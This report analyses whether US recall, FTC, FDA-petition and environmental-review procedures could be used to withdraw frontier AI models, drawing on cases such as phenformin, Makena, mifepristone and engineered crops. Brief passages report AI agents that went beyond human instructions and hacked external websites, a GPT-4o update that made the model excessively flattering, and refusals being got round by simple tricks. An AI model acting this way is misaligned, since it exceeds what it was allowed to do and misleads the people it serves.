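Petitioners may do better by asking for a rule than for an investigation. In November 2025 Kevin Clouse asked NHTSA to investigate the emergency door releases on the 2022 Tesla Model 3, which he said were hard to find. NHTSA refused, saying a new rule was the best way to deal with the issue. It then granted a separate petition, from a California resident, for a rule requiring obvious manual releases in all cars, according to Scientific American's *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*. Granting the petition starts the rulemaking process, but the agency has not committed to a new standard.

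### Consumer goods

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers most other household products, from toasters to cots. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to tell the CPSC immediately, in practice within 24 hours, when they have information reasonably suggesting that a product has a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard". Whether a hazard is substantial depends on the pattern of the defect, how many of the products have been sold, and how badly the product could hurt someone.

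Companies usually negotiate a recall with the CPSC. If a company refuses, the CPSC has to hold a trial-like hearing, which can take years, before it can order the company to stop distribution or to give customers a repair, replacement or refund.

When a danger is too urgent for a hearing, the CPSC can ask a federal court directly for an order against an "imminently hazardous" product, meaning one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. The best-known example is the government's December 1987 suit against the leading distributors of all-terrain vehicles, who agreed in a settlement the next year to stop selling new three-wheeled models. They did not have to refund existing owners, so the CPSC got what this report calls a withdrawal, not a recall.

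Members of the public cannot bring an imminent-hazard suit, but they can petition the CPSC to make a safety rule, and it must answer within a "reasonable time". Until Congress repealed the right in 1981, petitioners could also go to court and argue the case afresh if the CPSC rejected their petition or ignored it for 120 days. If they proved that the product posed an unreasonable risk and that the CPSC's inaction exposed people to it, the judge had to order the CPSC to start making a rule. A challenger of frontier AI would want something close to this right now.

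The Act still lets private people sue companies directly. Under 15 U.S.C. 2073, any interested person with standing can ask a federal court to enforce an existing safety rule or recall order, after giving 30 days' notice to the CPSC, the US Attorney General and the company. They cannot use this right to obtain a new recall order, so it helps when the CPSC has already acted and the company is ignoring it. The car statute has a similar follow-up procedure, which lets any interested person petition for a hearing on whether a manufacturer has properly notified owners. Few people use it. In 2008 NHTSA reported one petition for a hearing about a manufacturer's recall duties in the previous three years.

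### Recalling software

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had on US roads. NHTSA had spent more than two years investigating crashes involving Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and was concerned that it did too little to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but filed a recall. It sent the cars a software update, so no owner had to visit a garage. The update made the warnings more prominent and could suspend the automatic steering for drivers who kept ignoring them.

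A software recall can leave the product on the market and in use. After Tesla's Autopilot recall, owners kept their cars, Tesla kept selling new ones, and Autopilot stayed available. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

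Software can be fixed faster than hardware in a recall. NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026) found that 79% of vehicle recalls between 2021 and 2025 had a final remedy within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles. Owners of about six million vehicles waited more than a year.

AI developers already make this kind of correction without a regulator's involvement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering, and began rolling it back within days. If a US agency gained power to recall frontier models, developers would presumably offer a similar fix, such as a stricter filter, a retrained model, or a block on some kinds of question. That would disappoint people who think the model should not exist, much as a trailer hitch might have disappointed someone who wanted the recalled Jeeps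 off the road.

### Is a frontier model a product, and can it be defective?

Neither agency has clear authority over a general-purpose model. NHTSA regulates vehicles and vehicle equipment. In 2025, Tesla began putting xAI's chatbot Grok in its cars. If Grok distracted drivers dangerously, NHTSA could make Tesla change the cars, but it could not make xAI withdraw Grok from phones and computers.

The CPSC's authority under the Consumer Product Safety Act covers an "article" that companies make or distribute for consumers to use. A talking toy containing a language model is clearly an article, and the CPSC could recall it if it injured children. It is much harder to classify a model as an article when it runs on a developer's servers and people reach it through a website. The Act also addresses only death, injury and illness, so it would not cover harms such as fraud or job losses.

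Courts deciding claims for compensation have been a bit more flexible about treating software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling does not determine what the CPSC can recall.

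Europe has gone further towards treating software as a product, but mainly for compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, expressly covers software. The General Product Safety Regulation, which deals with recalls, applies to any "item" that consumers are likely to use, but it is less clear whether software on its own counts as an item. The regulation lists a product's ability to learn and evolve among the factors relevant to safety. Consumers can complain to their national authority, which can order a withdrawal or recall. A company that recalls a product must usually let consumers choose from at least two remedies out of repair, replacement and refund. The regulation fills gaps left by more specific EU laws, so the AI Act takes priority where it covers the same risk.

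Even if a model were legally a product, someone would have to identify what is wrong with it. A brake that doesn't stop the car is defective, but a general-purpose model has no single job to judge it by, and some of its most worrying abilities are also what customers pay for. A model that finds security holes in software is working properly whether the user is the software's owner or a criminal trying to break in.

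Safeguards are easier to judge. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons and a simple trick gets round the refusal, a safety feature has failed, much as a seat belt fails if it comes undone. A model that ignores its instructions is another fairly clear case, since it would be odd to call that normal operation. AI companies have recently disclosed that their agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) went beyond human instructions and hacked external websites, according to the Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

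However, NHTSA's habit of comparing a product with its competitors would cause trouble for a challenge to a frontier model. In rejecting the petition about pedals, the agency noted that other electric cars also slow down when the driver lifts off the accelerator. By that logic, a danger common to every leading model would not be a defect in any of them. But if the concern is about frontier models in general, a danger they all share should strengthen the challenge.

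The agency's staff also rank problems on a grid by how severe the harm is and how often it has happened. A fatal, hard-to-detect hazard gets a middling priority even with the lowest frequency score, but it needs more incidents to reach the top. A catastrophe that has never happened has no incidents to count. Plaintiffs face the same difficulty in federal court, although a regulator has more freedom to act early. According to Sidley, NHTSA opened one of its 2025 investigations into a self-driving operator based only on a media report, with no crash and no complaints.

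Outsiders would also have trouble getting evidence. Damavandi and Astvansh found that by the time NHTSA opened an investigation, manufacturers had received an average of 222 reports of harmful incidents and the agency had received 44. NHTSA narrows that gap by requiring manufacturers to submit data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims every quarter. A petitioner against an AI developer would have less evidence, since the developer holds the usage logs and most of the test results.

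### Why published weights cannot come back

A developer can withdraw a hosted model in about an hour by cutting off access, although this may be expensive and will break products that downstream providers have built on it.

Published weights are different because copies can remain available after the publisher withdraws a model. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, contained images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing versions without added safety measures. In August 2024 Runway, the company that had published the model, deleted it from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Other people uploaded copies, which anyone can still download.

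Car recalls depend on vehicles having identification numbers and registered owners, so the manufacturer knows whom to write to. Model weights have no equivalent, and a developer often doesn't know who has downloaded its model, who has copied it from somebody else, or which modified versions people have made. A regulator could order the original developer to stop distributing the model and the big hosting sites to remove their copies. This would make the model harder to find, particularly for casual users, but would do little against someone who already had a copy.

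Recalls also rely on the owner's cooperation. US law doesn't require drivers to get a recalled car fixed, and many don't, even though they have no reason to want bad brakes. If a model is recalled because it can help make a weapon, the people using it for that purpose are the most likely to ignore the recall. The useful time to object to open weights is therefore before publication, and neither of these recall systems has a procedure for that. Damavandi and Astvansh note that NHTSA, unlike the Food and Drug Administration, polices products only after they go on sale.

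### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers across most of the economy, is the closest thing the United States has to a national regulator for AI products. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices whether or not a model counts as an article. Anyone can send it a complaint, but it does not have to reply or meet a deadline, and private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act.

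In March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial deployment of GPT-4. It described the model as biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, and also asked for independent assessments before future releases.

The FTC never publicly ordered a halt. In July 2023 journalists obtained a long demand the FTC had sent to OpenAI for records about false statements concerning real people and about data security. It's unclear how much the complaint influenced this demand. GPT-4 stayed on sale, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025 because it had a newer model.

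The law is more promising than that history suggests. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh, so the FTC can act on future harm. It also doesn't need to have been injured itself to go to court. But it is unclear whether "likely" covers a small chance of enormous harm. In 2016, in a case about LabMD, a laboratory that had exposed patients' records, the FTC said that a low probability could be enough if the potential injury was large. A federal appeals court doubted this and said it did not read "likely" to include things with a low likelihood.

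The same court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD in 2018 because the order told the company to have a reasonable security programme without saying what that required. An order telling an AI company to make its model "reasonably safe" could fail for the same reason. An order to stop offering a named model would be much clearer, but the FTC would need far stronger evidence to justify it.

The FTC has made companies destroy AI systems. A 2021 settlement required the photo app Everalbum to delete the facial recognition algorithms it had built with users' photos. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Both settlements concerned a single company's conduct with a narrow tool, but they show that the FTC considers deleting a model a legitimate remedy, at least when the company built it improperly.

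Enforcement depends a lot on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order it had made a year earlier against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake reviews. The FTC now thought the order put an unjustified burden on AI innovation.

Less than a year later, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating the frontier developers. A senior official described an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). CBS News reports in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) that the agency opened the investigation that summer and confirmed it on September 30. A source told ABC News that it was a broad inquiry into the safety of AI systems. It also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and Capelouto and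 Gold (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026) expected the agency to demand information within weeks.

The FTC is investigating whether OpenAI and Anthropic have committed unfair or deceptive acts, which could lead to civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a blog post summarising CBS and ABC reports. Neither broadcaster described the specific conduct at issue. If the problem is misleading safety claims, the FTC could require the companies to change what they tell customers without withdrawing the models. An unfairness claim could support an order against the deployment itself.

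The FTC can compel developers to produce internal records, which no petitioner or complainant can do before a lawsuit. But the agency normally keeps those records confidential, and it can close an investigation without bringing a case. If it does, the public has no right to challenge that decision and might never see the evidence.

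## Petitions to withdraw a drug

Carmakers don't need NHTSA's permission to sell a new model, but drug companies need the FDA's. Under the federal drug statute (govinfo, *New drugs*), nobody may sell a new drug across state lines unless an FDA approval is in effect. An opponent of a drug can therefore ask the FDA to withdraw its own approval, and if the FDA agrees, the maker can no longer sell the drug. That approval is a much clearer target than a car owner has, although the FDA can take years to respond.

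### Filing a petition

Any "interested person" can send the FDA a citizen petition, and the agency's regulations define the term to cover anyone who wishes to take part in a proceeding. The petitioner doesn't need to have been injured or to have any connection with the drug. They must say what they want the FDA to do, give the supporting facts and law, and address any environmental impact. They must also certify that they have included any information they know of that is unfavourable to the petition. The FDA puts the petition on a public docket, where anyone can comment, including the drug's maker.

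The FDA must respond within 180 days by approving the petition, denying it, dismissing it as moot or sending a tentative response. A tentative response only has to explain why the agency hasn't reached a decision, according to the regulation's text in PocketLaw's *Citizen petition*, so the FDA can meet the deadline by writing to say that it needs more time. In August 2002 opponents of the abortion drug mifepristone petitioned the FDA to revoke the drug's approval, and the FDA denied the petition in March 2016.

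A petitioner can challenge a final denial in court, or ask a judge to order a decision if the FDA has delayed unreasonably. When reviewing a denial, the judge considers whether the FDA acted arbitrarily on the evidence it had, and does not decide independently whether the drug is safe. The petitioner also needs standing, which the medical groups in the 2024 mifepristone case lacked even though some of them had petitioned the FDA first.

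### Grounds for withdrawal

Section 505(e) of the drug statute, or 21 U.S.C. 355(e), tells the FDA to withdraw an approval, after offering the maker a hearing, if it finds any of the following:

- Experience or testing shows that the drug is unsafe under the approved conditions of use.
- New evidence, taken together with the old, shows that the drug is "not shown to be safe" under those conditions.
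- New information shows a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works.
- The application contained an untrue statement of a material fact.

(There is also a ground for missing patent information, and a few lesser ones for matters such as poor record-keeping.)

The phrase "not shown to be safe" helps a petitioner most, because it lets the FDA withdraw a drug without proving that it is dangerous, as long as new evidence undermines the earlier case for its safety. The FDA has to produce that evidence, but its hearing rules then put the burden of proof on whoever is defending the drug.

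eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* entitles a drug's maker to notice and the chance of a hearing before the FDA withdraws approval. In *Weinberger v. Hynson* (1973), the Supreme Court said the FDA can refuse a hearing to a company whose evidence plainly falls short of the legal standard, but that Hynson had submitted enough to get one. A petitioner has no matching right to make the FDA hold a hearing.

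Separately, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, can suspend an approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards if the Secretary finds "an imminent hazard to the public health". The Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938) reserves this power to the Secretary or an official acting as Secretary. A suspension also covers generic copies of the drug.

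### Phenformin, 1977

Phenformin lowered blood sugar in people with adult-onset diabetes. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the people who developed it. In October 1976 a committee of FDA advisers voted unanimously to take phenformin off the market, but it stayed on sale.

On April 22, 1977, the Health Research Group, part of Public Citizen, petitioned the Secretary to suspend phenformin. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings on May 6 and held a public hearing on the petition a week later. On July 25, 94 days after the petition, Secretary Joseph Califano suspended the drug's approval, the first use of this power, and gave companies 90 days to end general sales. A few patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks could still get the drug through a limited distribution scheme.

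Califano had unusually good estimates of the deaths phenformin was causing. FDA staff estimated that the drug killed between one in 8,000 and one in 500 users each year, or between four and 60 people a month. Ordinary withdrawal proceedings would take another six to twelve months, during which between 10 and 700 people could die.

Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep using phenformin. In *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), Judge Corcoran refused to block the drug's suspension. The plaintiffs argued that an imminent hazard had to be a sudden crisis, and that the evidence against the drug was years old. Corcoran thought it was enough that serious harm was substantially likely during the time ordinary proceedings would take.

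Corcoran also rejected the argument that other drugs might be just as dangerous, because Califano was free to act on phenformin first. NHTSA took nearly the opposite approach to Tesla's pedals. Opponents of frontier models would do much better under Corcoran's approach.

### Makena, 2019 to 2023

Withdrawal is much slower when a drug's main fault is that it doesn't work. In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, under its accelerated approval programme, which lets companies sell a drug on early evidence if they run another trial to confirm the benefit. The early evidence was that fewer women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, 11.0% of those on Makena and 11.5% of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies in the Makena group were no healthier.

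The company had the results by March 2019. Removing the drug took another four years:

- **October 2019:** Public Citizen petitioned for withdrawal. FDA advisers voted 9–7 in favour of it later that month.
- **October 2020:** The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal, and the maker asked for a hearing.
- **October 2022:** The FDA held the hearing over three days. Its advisers voted 14–1 against keeping Makena on the market.
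- **April 6, 2023:** The FDA commissioner and chief scientist withdrew the approval with immediate effect.

The maker could keep selling Makena for the two and a half years between the proposal and the decision. Congress changed the law in December 2022 to speed up the removal of drugs with accelerated approval.

Public Citizen filed a petition in both cases, but it's hard to say how much either achieved, because FDA staff and advisers had their own doubts about both drugs. The phenformin petition does seem to have sped up the process. The FDA had not moved to withdraw the drug in the six months after its advisers' vote, but it began proceedings two weeks after the petition arrived.

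### How often petitions succeed

Published success rates mostly describe petitions by drug companies against their competitors. When a patent is about to expire, the company selling the brand-name drug can petition the FDA to require extra tests of cheaper generic copies. Even if the petition fails, each month it delays the generics may be worth a lot of money to the company.

*Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti, 2017) found that brand-name companies filed nearly all petitions of this kind from 2011 to 2015, and that the FDA denied 92% of them. An earlier study by Carrier and Daryl Wander found that the FDA denied about 80% of the petitions that brand-name companies filed against generics between 2001 and 2010.

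In 2007, Congress set special rules for petitions that could delay a generic drug. CustomsMobile's *Citizen petitions and petitions for stay of action* explains which petitions they cover. The FDA must answer these petitions within 150 days, with no extensions, and may not delay a generic because of one unless public health requires it. Petitioners must also disclose who is paying them.

Those rules don't always help after the harm has occurred. In 2017 the FTC sued the drug company ViroPharma, alleging that it had made 43 submissions to the FDA and brought three lawsuits to keep generic versions of its antibiotic Vancocin off the market. The FDA had rejected the company's petition in 2012 and approved generics the same day. A federal appeals court dismissed the FTC's case in 2019 because the conduct had ended and the FTC could not show that ViroPharma was about to repeat it.

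The 92% figure is a poor guide to a public-interest group's chances of getting a brand-name drug withdrawn for safety reasons, because Carrier and Minniti's count would not normally include such a petition. Public Citizen's results are mixed. In August 1984, Health Secretary Margaret Heckler denied its petition to ban the anti-inflammatory drug phenylbutazone. She decided that new label warnings could deal with the risks, according to the Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*.

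A success rate based on petitions granted and denied would be hard to interpret, because a drug can be withdrawn after the FDA denies a petition against it. In 2006 Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to phase out the painkiller propoxyphene, sold as Darvon, because of overdose deaths. The FDA denied the petition in July 2009 but ordered a study of the drug's effects on the heart. The study found dangerous changes in heart rhythm at normal doses, and in November 2010 the maker withdrew the drug at the FDA's request.

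### The mifepristone lawsuits

Opponents of mifepristone are currently testing who can challenge a drug's approval in court. After the Supreme Court ruled that doctors opposed to the drug lacked standing to sue, Republican-led states took over as plaintiffs. UCLA Law's *The Mifepristone Litigation and Federal Action Tracker* lists three such cases.

Texas and Florida want a court to cancel the FDA's 2000 approval of the abortion pill and the later decisions that made it easier to get. Common Dreams' *Court Lets US Abortion Pill Access Continue* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Texas paused their case on August 31, 2026. The pause was to last until the FDA finished its own safety review or until December 1, whichever came first. Missouri, Kansas and Idaho are suing over the later decisions in a separate case in Missouri.

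Louisiana's challenge has got furthest. The state objects to a 2023 decision that let patients get mifepristone without seeing a clinician in person. It says mailed pills injure it by undermining its abortion ban and making its Medicaid programme pay for emergency care. Its fellow plaintiff, Rosalie Markezich, says a former partner coerced her into taking pills he had ordered in her name.

In April 2026 the district judge accepted that they had standing but declined to restore the old rule while the FDA was reviewing it. On May 1 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana and Texas, temporarily restored the rule (Bloomberg Tax, *Mailing Abortion Pills Temporarily Blocked By Fifth Circuit*, 2026). Two weeks later the Supreme Court put that order on hold, with Justices Alito and Thomas dissenting, so patients can still get the drug by mail while the case continues. The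 Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medication Abortion* (2026) covers the case up to that point.

The Trump administration has reopened the question of whether the 2023 decision was safe, but its *Brief for Federal Appellees* (Shumate, Raab et al., 2026) argues that Louisiana lacks standing to sue over it. At the September 9 hearing, a government lawyer told the judges that the link between the FDA's rules and Louisiana's injuries was too indirect, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump DOJ threads needle over Louisiana's bid to curb abortion drugs*. The judges also asked Louisiana tough questions about standing, Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit* reports. Georgetown Law's list of filings showed no ruling on the appeal as of October 1.

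The FDA told a court in October that its safety review of mifepristone would run into 2027, according to CBS News' *FDA's abortion pill safety review continuing into next year*. The agency expects to finish by March, according to Law360's *FDA Expects Mifepristone Safety Review Results By March*. Opponents and supporters of the drug have filed seven citizen petitions since January 2025, and six are still open.

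The ruling will matter to any state that wants to sue the federal government for allowing a dangerous AI model. Louisiana's injuries depend on what doctors, patients and, in Markezich's case, an abusive partner chose to do. A state complaining about AI-assisted crime would similarly have to rely on the choices of criminals.

People who want fewer restrictions on mifepristone have had an easier time getting courts to rule on the evidence. Federal judges in Hawaii (October 2025) and Virginia (July 2026) ruled that the FDA had not properly justified the restrictions it kept in 2023. The plaintiffs included clinicians and clinics that provide the drug. A group of Democratic-led states lost a similar case in Washington state, but the judge still ruled on whether the FDA's decision was reasonable. If a regulator restricted a frontier model, downstream providers with products built on it would probably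 have little trouble suing, while people who thought the restrictions were too weak would face the same problem as Louisiana.

### What frontier models lack

No US agency approves frontier models, so if someone petitioned against one, there would be no approval to revoke. The government sees some of these models before release, but that arrangement is officially voluntary. A petitioner could ask a regulator to act against a model, but would be in the same position as someone complaining to the FTC.

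Someone who wants an AI model withdrawn also generally has to prove that it is dangerous, because the developer can sell it without showing any regulator that it is safe. A drug company, by contrast, must show that its product is safe before selling it and may have to show it again later.

Frontier models also lack an agreed measure of safety for a stated use. The FDA approves a drug for particular patients, at a set dose, for a specific condition, so its staff could count the deaths among phenformin users and compare them with deaths from other treatments. A general-purpose model has no list of approved uses. Doctors may prescribe a drug off-label, meaning for a purpose the FDA has not approved, and almost all uses of a general-purpose model would be off-label.

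Even the emergency power would fit badly. The hypothetical model from the discussion of standing has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that kills 1 in 100 Americans. With a population of about 340 million, that is 3,400 expected deaths a year, or about 280 a month, nearly five times the highest estimate for phenformin. But phenformin was almost certain to kill somebody while the FDA held its hearings. If hearings on the model took a year, there would be a 99.9% chance that it contributed to no catastrophe in that time. That risk would be hard to call a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm, the phrase Corcoran relied on.

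A court might still uphold a Secretary's decision to act, because Corcoran gave Califano wide discretion. Califano's first consideration was the severity of the possible harm. But the decision would be the Secretary's alone, and a petitioner could not force the Secretary to act.

### An approval system for AI

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed an agency that would keep some algorithms off the market until their makers showed they were safe and effective. The proposal has become more popular as models have become more capable.

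The best argument for requiring approval before an AI system is released is that it would produce evidence. Drug companies pay for large trials because they can't sell their drugs without them. AI developers also test their models, but they largely decide which tests to run and how bad a result must be to stop a release. If they needed approval, a regulator could make those decisions, and outsiders would have a written decision to challenge.

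A company needs the FDA's clearance before it can test a new drug on people in the United States, and the FDA can halt a trial at any point. An equivalent rule for AI could apply early enough to cover models that a developer uses only internally, as well as the publication of weights, which a regulator cannot undo.

The FDA can restrict access to a drug instead of banning it. Mifepristone has stayed on sale for 26 years with conditions on who can prescribe it and how patients get it. An AI regulator could similarly approve a model with strong hacking skills only for vetted security teams.

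In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly. They point out that the regulated product is hard to define, the size of the risks is deeply uncertain, harm can spread beyond the user, and many companies contribute to the final system.

Some of these problems look manageable. Drug makers change their products too, and the FDA requires them to submit major changes for approval. An AI regulator could require the same of developers who update their own models, although it would struggle to keep up with thousands of outside developers modifying a published model. Harm to people other than the user is arguably a reason to require approval, since those people never agreed to take the risk.

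Uncertainty about the size of the risks is much harder to deal with. The FDA approved Makena because of an encouraging early result, and the drug turned out not to help babies. Safety tests for AI have the same weakness. A model's score on virology questions might be weak evidence of whether it would help someone make a weapon, and nobody can run the trial that would settle it. Researchers can give volunteers a harmless version of the task and measure how much better those with the model do than those without it. This is much more informative than the virology questions, but it leaves out the attacker's motives, skill and access to materials.

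Requiring approval would also delay new models. The FDA aims to finish a standard drug review about ten months after it accepts the application, by which time many AI models would be nearly obsolete. The delay would deny people useful products and might help foreign developers catch up. A regulator could shorten the process by looking only at safety, since customers can judge for themselves whether a chatbot is useful. But approval would probably still favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, and those companies could petition against each other's models, as drug makers do.

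An approval system also gives politicians power over the products it covers. The FDA loosened the mifepristone rules under two presidents and began reviewing them again under a third, and the Health Secretary could in principle suspend the drug's approval immediately. Anyone who wants a regulator to be able to withdraw a frontier model should consider how it would use that power under a president they distrust.

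A narrower system seems easier to defend than a full copy of the FDA. It would apply only to frontier models and would require developers to show that a new model doesn't add much risk of a few named disasters, such as a biological attack. Congress could create the approval requirement and assign the burden of proof in a single statute, but it can't legislate an agreed way of measuring the danger. Without one, a strict regulator could refuse every application if developers had to prove safety, and petitions would nearly always fail if opponents had to prove danger.

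## Environmental impact challenges

Opponents of a dam or a genetically engineered crop can argue that officials approved it without properly studying its environmental effects, while opponents of a drug argue that the evidence no longer supports its approval. Opponents who challenge the environmental study don't have to prove that the project is dangerous, so the argument appeals to anyone worried about a technology with unknown risks. In 1984 activists used this argument to stop what would have been the first deliberate release of genetically engineered organisms into the open environment.

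### What the law requires

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, applies to any "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the human environment. Before taking such an action, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement describing the likely effects, any unavoidable harms and the alternatives. An agency that isn't sure whether the effects are significant can write a shorter environmental assessment first, and need not go further if it finds they aren't. Agencies can also list routine kinds of action as "categorical exclusions", which need neither document.

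Challengers sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suing federal agencies, because NEPA doesn't give anyone a right to sue. They ask a judge to find that the agency's environmental study was missing or inadequate. If they win, the judge can cancel the approval, halt the project until the agency finishes the study, or send the matter back to the agency and leave the approval in force. The victory is usually temporary, because an agency that has done a proper study can approve the project no matter how bad the findings are.

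Standing is also easier to establish when an agency has failed to prepare a required environmental study. In a footnote to *Lujan*, Justice Scalia gave the example of a proposed dam that needs a federal licence. Somebody living next to the site can sue over a missing impact statement without showing that it would change the agency's decision, even if the dam is years from completion. People at the other end of the country cannot sue, because the dam would not affect their interests.

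Courts relax the rules on redress and imminence for claims over skipped studies, but they still require a concrete stake. Walter Wagner's collider suit, which was about a skipped study, failed on appeal because he lacked one. The relaxed rules would slightly help the 500,000-member group in the hypothetical AI claim, since it wouldn't have to show that a proper study would have kept the model off the market. It would still have to persuade a judge that the model puts its members at credible risk.

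### The frost bacteria

In the early 1980s Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, genetically altered bacteria that normally help frost form on plants. They hoped the altered bacteria would displace the natural ones and protect crops from the cold, and they wanted to test them outdoors on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. They needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) because their university received NIH money for genetic research.

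NIH's advisers first voted 7–5 in favour, with two abstentions. After the scientists cut the test from six sites to one, the advisers backed it 19–0, and NIH's director approved it in June 1983. Three environmental groups and two individuals sued that September. One of the groups was the Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin. A week before the planned start, a federal judge blocked the test and barred NIH from approving any other outdoor release.

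In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld the order against the Berkeley test of engineered bacteria. NIH had identified the spread of engineered organisms as a hazard in its 1976 impact statement. When it reviewed this experiment, it recorded only one sentence about that hazard, which a reviewer had taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. The sentence conceded that a few bacteria might travel and survive, but NIH had not considered what effects they might have.

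Much of the ruling would help someone challenging an AI model. The university argued that the court had no power over it because NEPA binds only federal agencies. The judges replied that the experiment could not lawfully proceed without a valid federal approval, so they could stop the university too. They considered the groups' objections, even though none had been raised during NIH's review, because the issue was so important to the public. They also refused to let NIH avoid a full study simply by saying that the effects were unknown. A House subcommittee had called outdoor releases a "low probability, high consequence risk", and many people would describe an AI catastrophe the same way.

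But the court lifted the ban on approving other releases, so the activists had to challenge each experiment separately. The court also decided the case seven years before *Lujan*, and none of the university's four procedural objections on appeal concerned standing. A defendant today would probably start with standing, and the groups would need a member who lived or farmed near the test plot. The activists' victory delayed tests of frost-preventing bacteria by about three years, until April 1987, when tests went ahead in California.

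A challenge can also come too early. The Foundation on Economic Trends sued over the Army's plan to renovate a test facility at Dugway, Utah, where it might later work with engineered organisms. According to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985), a summary by a legal reporting service, the judge found the Army's assessment of the renovation inadequate but did not require it to study the future tests, because they were only "contemplated" and not yet "proposed". A court would probably give the same answer to someone who opposed a federally approved data centre because of the models it might one day train.

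### The engineered alfalfa

Farmers had a stronger claim to standing in the Supreme Court case *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). Monsanto had engineered alfalfa, a crop grown mainly for animal feed, to survive its weedkiller Roundup. Federal rules presumed that engineered plants like this one were pests until the Department of Agriculture decided otherwise, so Monsanto needed the department to deregulate its alfalfa before it could sell the crop freely.

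The department did so in 2005 without writing an impact statement, after nearly 300 field trials over eight years. Two conventional seed farms and several environmental groups sued about eight months later. They didn't ask for a temporary order during the case, and in about two years more than 3,000 farmers planted an estimated 220,000 acres of the new alfalfa.

The trial judge accepted that the crop was harmless to people and livestock, but found that the department hadn't properly addressed how far the engineered gene would spread to other farms, or whether the crop would encourage weeds that Roundup couldn't kill. The judge cancelled the deregulation, forbade even a partial deregulation until the department finished an environmental impact statement, and banned almost all new planting nationwide.

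The Supreme Court agreed that the farmers had standing. Their fields were at substantial risk of picking up the gene, so they would have to pay for tests to reassure customers who wanted conventional alfalfa. One farmer had already begun contracting with growers abroad. These costs counted as an injury even if the gene never reached their crops. In *Clapper*, by contrast, the lawyers' spending on travel did not count because the surveillance they feared was too uncertain.

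An AI equivalent of these farmers is hard to find. A photo library that promises human-made pictures might have to pay to keep AI-generated ones out, but that harm is purely commercial. The farmers' losses came from a gene spreading between fields, which is the kind of harm an environmental study is supposed to examine.

The farmers lost on the remedy, by seven votes to one. The Court said that a NEPA violation does not create a presumption in favour of an injunction. A plaintiff must show an irreparable injury that money cannot fix, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that granting one would not harm the public interest. A limited deregulation, with wide gaps between fields, might not harm the farmers, and they could sue again if it did.

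Monsanto's victory was also more limited than it looked. Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Decision in Monsanto case* (2010) pointed out that neither the company nor the government had challenged the cancellation of the deregulation, so the crop still had to wait for the government to comply with NEPA. The department finished its impact statement in December 2010 and fully deregulated the alfalfa the next month. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision, reasoning that once the department had found that the alfalfa was not a plant pest, it had no power to keep regulating the crop, regardless of any other harms described in the impact statement.

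Critics think the Court's test for injunctions is too demanding. Boudreaux (2025), in *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions*, argues that it has led courts to stop ongoing violations inconsistently, partly because it treats irreparable injury as a separate hurdle. An older appeals court decision would help opponents of open AI weights much more. According to ELR's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), the First Circuit held that approving a project without a proper study is itself an environmental harm, because the project becomes harder to stop later. That reasoning fits open weights, which are very hard to withdraw once people have downloaded them. After the alfalfa case, though, a plaintiff would have to prove this harm to the judge instead of relying on a general rule.

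### Judges told to defer

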